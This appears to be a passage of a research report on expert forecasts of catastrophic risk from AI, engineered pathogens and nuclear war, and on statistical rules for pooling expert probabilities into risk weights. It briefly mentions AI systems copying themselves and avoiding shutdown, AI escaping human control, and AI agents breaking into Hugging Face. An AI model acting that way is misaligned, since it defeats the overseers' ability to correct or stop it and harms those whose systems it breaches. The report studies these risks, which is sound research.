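The two groups' forecasts for engineered pathogens differed more as the death toll rose. The experts' forecast was 2.6 times the superforecasters' for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, 3.75 times for one that kills more than 10%, and 100 times for extinction. They seem to disagree less about whether a terrible pandemic could happen than about whether it could kill nearly everyone. The experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, which is hard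 to reconcile with their 3% chance of a far worse event by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

Changing the end date of a forecast can affect the ratio between two risks more than changing the panel does. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, a fiftieth of their figure for nuclear weapons. For 2100, their AI figure was about half their nuclear figure. Their ratio therefore changed by a factor of 27 between the two dates, whereas the two groups' ratios for 2100 differ by a factor of less than 3.

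The numbers only partly support Hadshar's claim that the superforecasters agree with the philosopher Toby Ord about the ratios between extinction risks, though not about their levels. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, a ratio of 100. The superforecasters' ratio for extinction is about 5. Ord also considered engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered them about a seventh as dangerous. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

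Participants also divided money and researchers among the risks, which is close to giving weights directly. Both groups gave AI the largest share almost every time. The exception was that superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on these risks. The other questions were about adding to existing efforts, so people could favour AI because they thought it was neglected, even if they thought nuclear war was more likely.

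### How little the debate changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody could soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

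Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens after the tournament than before it. The superforecasters' median forecast fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. However, 14 biological experts answered before the tournament and only seven answered afterwards, so the experts' median may have risen because of which experts dropped out.

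The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the Institute's announcement, participants described hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for replies. One had wanted to hold calls to examine the assumptions behind the disagreements. Recruitment probably mattered too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have long taken AI risk seriously.

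A survey after the tournament suggests that some of the disagreement was about when very capable AI would arrive. Among those who answered it, the experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, the figures were 6% and 1%. For extinction by 2200 under the same assumption, they were 7% and 3%. The comparison is loose because the conditional questions did not specify AI as the cause of extinction. Still, risk weights rest on conditional forecasts like these, and the relative gap between the groups was smaller in them.

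### An attempt to find the source of the gap

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants, who were 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

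The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

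The organisers had selected people for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't show how far apart typical experts are, but it can illustrate how such disagreement would affect risk weights. If everyone agreed that engineered pathogens had a 1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, the weight of AI escaping human control, compared with pathogens, would be 0.95 for the concerned group and 0.11 for the skeptics.

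Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. In one of the Institute's illustrations, someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some finding by 2030. They would lower their forecast to 6.2% if the finding is made and raise it to 29.7% if it isn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 25%, as they should if the person is consistent.

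One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they were weak cruxes.

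The groups disagreed more about what would happen after AI became very capable than about whether it would. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

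The two groups reached different views from different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. These outcomes go beyond existential catastrophe, so the longer period only partly explains why the two estimates were closer.

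### Surveys of researchers and economists

More recent surveys reach far more people but don't ask them to compare the chances of different disasters. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result doesn't provide risk weights, because one researcher might favour a slowdown for fear of engineered viruses and another for fear of AI systems that improve themselves.

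Agreement on policy gives little information about the level of risk, because people can want the same policies even when their forecasts differ widely. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The wording of a question also affects which risks come up. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not feature prominently in their answers. People may respond to such a question with a likely harm rather than the deadliest one, as they may when asked about "concern" in Grace and colleagues' survey.

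Economists may mean something different by "AI risk". Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column about a poll of economists, mentions extinction but concentrates on overvalued shares and on AI investment so large that a slump could damage the whole economy. An economist and a virologist who both rated "AI risk" as severe might be rating different risks.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

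*Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The distinction is useful for setting risk weights because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

Some factual disagreements could end within a few years. Laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps novices grow a virus, and realistic attack simulations can test the doubts that divided the two groups in SaferAI's cyber pilot. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect their views more than theory. After that study, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This may count as such a demonstration, and it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

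Causal disagreements about the distant future are harder to resolve, because the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Forecasting records might show whom to trust, but so far neither side has a clearly better one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

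Organisers can settle disagreements about definitions by choosing a definition before they question the experts. The tournament's death threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 times MIT's. Organisers also need a rule for which disasters count as caused by AI. Different views on this may have contributed to the disagreement in LEAP.

No experiment can show how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive. Suppose every catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive would treat extinction as ten times as bad, while someone who also counts the people who would never be born might treat it as a thousand times as bad, or more. With the superforecasters' medians, AI's weight among the three risks is 0.50 if extinction is ten times as bad and 0.81 if it is a thousand times as bad. If extinction counted no more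 than any other catastrophe, AI's weight would be 0.31, behind nuclear weapons. If a panel forecasts extinction and lesser catastrophes separately, the people who use the index can choose how much worse to treat extinction.

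## Combining many judgments into one set of weights

An index needs one weight for each capability, even when experts disagree. The aggregation rule is the calculation that combines their answers into a single number. When those answers are as small and widely spread as forecasts of AI catastrophe, the choice of rule can determine which of two capabilities gets the larger weight.

Suppose five experts each estimate the chance that a high level of capability A would lead to a catastrophe within ten years, then do the same for capability B. The two catastrophes would be equally severe. The chance at the low level is small enough to ignore, so each estimate is also the risk added by going from the low level to the high one. The last column shows the weight A would get from each expert's estimates alone.

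| Expert | Capability A | Capability B | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5% | 3% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.83 |

Three common rules give three different weights. The last two columns apply these weights to models X and Y from the first example, which tied when A's weight was about 0.54.

| Rule | Pooled A | Pooled B | A's weight | Model X | Model Y |
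|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.32% | 2.16% | 0.71 | 68 | 57 |
| Median | 1% | 2% | 0.33 | 53 | 67 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.44% | 1.81% | 0.44 | 58 | 64 |

X looks more dangerous under the mean, and Y does under the other two, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean, also called the linear pool, is

p = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

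where pᵢ is an expert's probability and vᵢ is the say that expert gets. The vᵢ add up to 1, and usually each is 1/n. They are weights on people, not the risk weights on capabilities.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each of several rules gives exactly the right probability. Averaging the probabilities is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging in such a case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is 5.5%.

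The mean also has a Brier score that is never worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out. The geometric mean of odds doesn't guarantee this. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

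The drawback is that the highest answers dominate. Expert 5's answer accounts for three quarters of the pooled figure for A. If that expert had said anything below 6% instead of 20%, Y would have ranked above X under the mean as well.

The median is the middle answer, so the highest estimate could be 20% or 90% without changing it. This protects the result from a careless or eccentric panellist, but it also limits the influence of a panellist who gives an extreme answer because they know something the others don't. If 51 experts put a risk at 0.1% and 49 put it at 20%, the median is 0.1%, which in effect ignores nearly half the panel.

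The geometric mean of odds falls between the other two in this example. It converts each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),  p = O/(1 + O)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. For small probabilities, the rule treats all tenfold changes as about equal in size. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while their mean is about 25%. According to Tammet and colleagues, the rule is exactly right when two sources repeat the same evidence. It is also right when the sources have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies.

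Taking the geometric mean of the odds limits the effect of a common mistake, which is answering "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". If four experts put a risk at 1% and a fifth makes this mistake, the arithmetic mean rises to 10.8%, but the geometric mean of odds rises only to about 2.5%.

Its weakness is that very low estimates can change the result a lot. If expert 1 had put A at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean would have fallen only from 5.32% to 5.30%. The geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 1.44% to 0.37%, and A's weight from 0.44 to 0.17. This sensitivity is uncomfortable because few people can tell one in a thousand from one in a million by introspection. An answer of exactly zero, which a few people in the persuasion tournament gave for AI extinction, makes the pooled figure zero whatever everyone else thinks. Organisers who use this rule need to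 decide beforehand how to handle zeros, for example by setting a floor.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the same idea is known as the logarithmic pool. It takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(k) ∝ p₁(k)^v₁ × p₂(k)^v₂ × … × pₙ(k)^vₙ

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of one expert who assigns 60%, 36% and 4% to three outcomes and another who assigns 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4, and their geometric mean is 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of the percentages is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. An organiser could use the geometric mean to pool the MIT panel's distributions over five levels of harm, but if even one expert gave no points to "catastrophic", the group's probability of catastrophe would be zero.

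### Extremizing

Forecasters often push the pooled answer further from 50%, which is known as extremizing. The usual version multiplies the average log-odds by a number γ greater than 1:

pooled log-odds = γ × (average of the experts' log-odds)

Experts may each hold a different piece of the evidence, so averaging their forecasts can give a result that is too close to even odds. In Tammet and colleagues' example, two sources start from even odds, each sees independent evidence, and each reports 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would say 94%, but the mean and the geometric mean of odds both stay at 80%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites two earlier papers which show that the mean is, on average, not extreme enough. In the mathematical model of *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), moving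 the pooled forecast slightly closer to 0% or 100% is more likely to improve it than to damage it.

For a catastrophe, moving the pooled probability away from 50% means moving it towards zero. With γ = 1.5, the pooled figure for A falls from 1.44% to 0.18% and the figure for B from 1.81% to 0.25%. A's weight changes much less, from 0.44 to 0.41, because both figures fall by a similar factor.

Extremizing can also push the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start from a base rate of 1%, and each then finds separate evidence that doubles the odds, so each reports about 2%. Combining all the evidence doubles the odds twice and gives about 3.9%. Extremizing with γ = 2, which for two experts means multiplying their odds together, gives 0.04%, because it counts the low base rate twice. Tammet and colleagues correct this by dividing out the duplicate base rate, so that the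 answer moves away from the experts' shared starting point rather than away from 50%. This requires a shared starting point, which the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk plainly didn't have. Without one, extremizing forecasts of catastrophe seems a bad idea.

### Which rule has been most accurate

The largest of these comparisons, *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021), tested 21 rules on forecasts of whether social science findings would replicate, and a smaller number of them on two sets of forecasts about political events. An extremized mean did best overall. The plain mean and the median were among the worst, and the average of log-odds was mediocre on most measures in the replication forecasts. But the differences were small. Brier scores on one set of 155 events ranged only from 0.09 to 0.10,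 and Hanea and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking.

Other comparisons don't settle the matter. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in forecasting-tournament data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled forecasts by language models and found that it helped to learn each model's weight from past questions. With learned weights, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 comparisons. Each comparison had more than 1,000 shared subquestions with known answers, but few or no such questions exist for AI catastrophes.

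None of these rankings is likely to hold for very small probabilities. In Hanea and colleagues' three datasets, between 19% and 52% of the events happened or findings replicated. They suggest that extremizing worked there because the average forecast was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. For rare catastrophes, a forecast below 50% is almost always on the right side, but it is unclear how far below 50% it should be.

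Brier scores hardly reflect that. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who overstates it fivefold, at 5%, can expect a score only 0.0016 worse than someone who says 1%, and one who understates it tenfold, at 0.1%, can expect a score only 0.00008 worse. Both differences are much smaller than the gaps between rules in Hanea and colleagues' data. Counting correct yes-or-no calls is even less useful. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so for catastrophes all three would count as "no".

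In principle, outcomes could show which rule is more accurate, but collecting them would mean risking catastrophes. Over a hundred questions like the one about capability A, the mean would predict about five catastrophes, and the geometric mean of odds would predict one or two.

So the choice depends on why the experts differ. Most people who forecast AI risk have read much the same papers and incident reports, which is a reason not to extremize. Their disagreements, at least those that the adversarial collaboration traced, seem to come more from competing views of how the world works than from separate pieces of evidence. That is close to the situation in which averaging is correct, so the mean is the better default for estimating expected harm. One objection is that some answers of 20% come from people who are careless with small numbers, and the mean gives them the most influence. Publishing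 the geometric mean of odds alongside the mean shows how much the result depends on the highest answers.

### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules can give some experts more say than others. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) bases each expert's say on a test. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the procedure in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

The test consists of seed questions. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts aren't supposed to. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are up to 35 questions of interest. For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark off four intervals, and if an expert judges uncertainty well, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in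 them.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. If M is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have, the organisers calculate

D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert scores 0.83, the best possible result, if 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in their four intervals. Counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 give 0.39, and Hanea and Nane caution that the difference between these two scores means little. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has six of the ten answers outside the 5% to 95% range and scores about 0.002.

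An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the scale that interval k covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' answers (and the true answer, for seed questions), extended at each end by a margin that is usually 10%. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The organisers average each expert's scores over the questions. Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as they easily could for catastrophes.

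Each expert's say is then proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cutoff α:

vᵢ ∝ calibrationᵢ × informationᵢ if calibrationᵢ ≥ α, and otherwise vᵢ = 0

Suppose that in the panel of five, expert 2 has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, while expert 4 has 0.39 and 1.21. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.46 for expert 2 and 0.47 for expert 4. Expert 5 gives very narrow ranges and has an information score of 2.5, but a calibration score of only 0.002. A calibration cutoff of 0.05 excludes expert 5 and, we suppose, experts 1 and 3. Experts 2 and 4 then count almost equally. The pooled figures are about 2.8% for A and 2.0% for B, so A's weight is 0.58 and X is narrowly ahead.

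The calibration score can vary by several orders of magnitude between experts, while the information score usually varies by much less, so an expert can't make up for being wrong by being confident. Organisers can set the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05, or try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff and keep the one that gives the pooled answer the best combined score on the seed questions. Either way, many experts may get no weight. Of 322 experts in earlier studies, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with no weight still helps to set the scale, and often knew much the same things as the experts who did get weight.

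In past studies, weights of this kind have mostly done at least as well as equal weights, but the experts in those studies were estimating quantities, such as the number of infections in a province. Hanea and colleagues note that scoring people on the probabilities of single events takes many more seed questions, because the scores are less stable. The classical model would therefore suit estimates of how many ransomware groups exist or how much an attack costs, but it would be hard to use for the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. My five experts would need a long test on other rare events before anyone could say which of them to trust.

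### Agreeing on one distribution

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan at the University of Sheffield, combines judgments by discussion instead of by formula. Experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's distributions, and the experts argue about the differences. Finally, they agree on one distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if it matches no expert's own opinion.

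Discussion can reveal why experts disagree, which a formula would not. Expert 5 might explain that their 20% for capability A includes attacks by governments, which the other four had left out. The group could then agree on what the question covers, whereas taking the mean would combine answers to two different questions.

A drawback of reaching agreement through discussion is that the result depends on who is in the room. Hanea and Nane list dominating personalities and other group biases among the risks of bringing experts together, and they consider mathematical rules more transparent. If a SHELF group agreed on 3% for A, that figure would also not show the two-hundredfold gap between its members, so organisers should publish the members' private judgments too. Cooke proposes that experts and organisers commit to a method before anyone sees the results, instead of having to agree on the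 answer. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* notes that in practice procedures often mix discussion and calculation, as the IDEA protocol does.

### Averaging the risks or averaging the weights

With any of these methods, organisers must also choose when to combine the answers. They can pool the probabilities and calculate one set of weights, or calculate each expert's weights and pool those. Using the mean, pooling the probabilities first gives A a weight of 0.71, and X leads. Calculating each expert's weights first gives A the average of 0.11, 0.33, 0.33, 0.63 and 0.83, which is 0.45, and Y leads.

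The reason is easiest to see by adding up each expert's total risk. If Tᵢ is expert i's figure for A plus the figure for B, and wᵢ is the weight that expert would give A, then

A's weight from averaged probabilities = Σ Tᵢwᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

Averaging the probabilities first therefore gives the same result as averaging the experts' weights with each expert counted in proportion to their total risk estimate. Expert 5's total is 24% and the panel's totals add up to 37.4%, so Expert 5 has 64% of the influence on the result. Expert 1 has about 2%.

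This is reasonable if the index is meant to track expected harm. A mistaken weight matters little if expert 1 is right and neither capability causes much harm, but underweighting A would be a serious mistake if expert 5 is right that the harm is large and comes mostly from A.

Averaging the weights makes more sense if the organisers think the levels mainly reflect temperament. There was some evidence for this in the persuasion tournament, where people with high estimates for AI risk also tended to have high estimates for other risks. A pessimistic expert may be no better than an optimistic one at judging whether biology is more dangerous than cyber offence, in which case there is no reason to give the pessimist thirty times the influence. Averaging the weights also suits an index meant to represent the opinion of a profession, where each member should count equally.

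The form of the question can determine whether organisers average weights or risks, without anybody noticing. Experts who divide 100 points among capabilities, or who use swing weights, never state how large the total risk is, so organisers can average their weights but can't recover the average risks. Two panels with the same beliefs could therefore report weights of 0.45 and 0.71 for the same capability, if the first answered in points and the second in probabilities.

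The geometric mean largely avoids the problem. Taking the geometric mean of the five experts' ratios of A to B gives a weight of 0.43, close to the 0.44 from pooling the odds first. The results are close because a factor that multiplies all of one expert's answers cancels out whether the ratios are taken before or after pooling. With the median, the order makes no difference in this example, but it can reverse the ranking in others, as it did for the three experts who disagreed about cyber offence and AI research.

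### Drawing one expert at a time

The order matters even more when a risk is the product of several estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 with a 50% chance. The first expects 1 successful attack a year and the second 500, for an average of 250.5. If the organisers average the inputs first, they get 505 attacks with a 30% chance of success, a combination neither expert holds, which gives 151.5 successful attacks.

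*Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of studies in health economics, nonetheless found that researchers generally pooled the experts' inputs. Only one study ran its model separately for each expert and then pooled the results.

The cyberattack simulation by Murray and colleagues avoids such mixtures because each run uses only one expert's answers. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to be skilled, and using one expert per run keeps those beliefs together. Over many runs, the simulation produces the linear pool of the experts' results.

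For risk weights, a run should take the same expert's answers for every capability. In the panel of five, A's weight then varies from 0.11 to 0.83. If a run could take A and B from different experts, it might combine expert 1's 0.1% for A with expert 5's 4% for B, or expert 5's 20% for A with expert 1's 0.8% for B. A's weight would then range from 0.02 to 0.96, and some of that spread would come from comparing an optimist's view of one risk with a pessimist's view of the other. Using the same expert's answers throughout is possible only if the same people answer about every capability, so it can't be done with separate panels for biology and cyber offence.

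When experts give whole distributions, organisers could also average the values at each percentile, a method that *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* contrasts with averaging the probabilities. Suppose one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for some quantity are 5, 15 and 25, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. Most of that range lies between 25 and 40, where both experts thought the truth was very unlikely to be. Drawing one expert at a time keeps two separate humps, which represents the panel's disagreement more accurately.

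### Reporting a range

The same simulation can show how uncertain the weights are. Suppose each of the five experts thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true ratio of A to B is within a factor of three of their own estimate. Each run picks an expert, draws a ratio from that expert's distribution (here a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and converts it to a weight. The results, which can be calculated directly in a case this simple, are as follows.

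| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Median weight for A | 0.43 |
| Middle 80% of weights for A | 0.08 to 0.87 |
| Share of runs in which A outranks B | 43% |
| Share of runs in which model X scores above model Y | 40% |

This panel has hardly settled A's weight, which ranges from 0.08 to 0.87, and the single figures of 0.71 and 0.44 both hide that. The shares are often more useful than the range because they relate to decisions somebody might make. If X had scored above Y in 97% of runs, the width of the range would hardly matter for comparing those two models. With three or more capabilities, organisers should report the share for each pair, since the weights must add up to 1 and readers can tell little from one capability's range about which of the others it outranks.

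A can deserve a larger weight than B even though it comes first in only 43% of runs. When it does come first, it is sometimes far ahead, which is why the average probabilities give it a weight of 0.71. The share is useful for judging which capability most experts would rank higher, while the weight from the averages is the better guide for limiting expected deaths. Treating the 43% as a probability also assumes that each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. With a panel this small, one more expert who sided with A could raise the share to about half.

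## How far the judgments can be checked

No single event can show whether a risk weight is correct. If an AI-assisted pandemic happened next year, it would show that such a thing was possible, but not whether its chance had been 1% or 20%, and nobody could observe the same year with a weaker AI system. Waiting would help little. In the biology survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed a virology test. Fifty years without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by less than 2 to 1, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 years. The value judgments built into a weight could not be confirmed by any observation.

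Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that expert judgments usually can't be checked directly, because people mostly consult experts when they lack the data to check the answers. Researchers can instead score the same experts on seed questions, wait for their short-term forecasts to come due, or run an experiment on one step between an AI capability and the harm. These checks are evidence about the weights only if skill at the questions researchers can check carries over to the ones they can't.

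### The record on seed questions

The best evidence on seed questions comes from studies that used Cooke's classical model, which weights each expert by their score on these questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 of these studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. In total, 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 140 of the experts had calibration scores above the usual 5% cutoff, according to the review's appendix, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

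That is a poor result, because the cutoff is lenient when there are few questions. On ten questions, an expert's ranges should contain nine of the true answers. An expert whose ranges miss four, with two true answers too low and two too high, can still score 0.10. Most experts who fail have probably given ranges that are much too narrow, or have consistently guessed too high or too low.

Calibration scores also varied within panels, with the best typically at least 10,000 times the worst, and most panels had one or two members who passed. To test whether luck explained these differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with about 2.5 expected by chance. Some people seem to be consistently better than others at judging their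 own uncertainty, at least within one sitting.

There is more dispute about whether organisers can exploit those differences. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the seed questions that set the weights. An earlier test found the same in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the earlier test judged the method by its own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights.

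A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score them on the rest. When Cooke and colleagues used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, with a combined score 63% higher on average. The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges, as the average calibration score was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. This trade-off is questionable for a catastrophe index, because the upper ends of the ranges contribute so much of the expected harm.

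Splitting the seed questions also leaves few for testing. A study with ten seed questions uses eight to set the weights and two to test them. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. The researchers accept that such tests support the general method, not any particular set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who estimated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

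The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when the questions share a cause, one surprise can push many true answers in the same direction and give a well-calibrated expert a very low score. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed the standard score at a cutoff that only 5% should fail. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions about AI would be especially prone to this problem, because scores in mathematics, coding and hacking all depend on how fast AI improves in general.

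Organisers can get much of the benefit without testing anyone. Cooke and colleagues compared ways of predicting the true answers to the seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Most of that improvement comes from asking experts for ranges, which can be done without seed questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to the true answer of 200.

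*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that adding experts makes averages of single best guesses worse, because a bigger panel is more likely to include a wild outlier. This is a good reason to ask experts for ranges when a risk model needs quantities such as the number of ransomware groups.

Relevant seed questions exist for parts of a risk model. In one of the 49 studies, 12 experts estimated the doses at which bioterror agents harm people, and also answered 12 seed questions. Seed questions about how many people would want to use such an agent are much harder to write, and an expert who deserves a high score on doses could know nothing useful about motives. Colson and Cooke note that there may be no predictive expertise to find where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

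### Short-term forecasts in the persuasion tournament

The 2022 persuasion tournament allows a different check, because its participants forecast both near-term events and extinction. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

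| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad has since become easy for AI. Several systems got a perfect score in July 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026*.

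The four outcomes are not independent, for the reason Calleo gives. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence may be little stronger than the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 from a single question.

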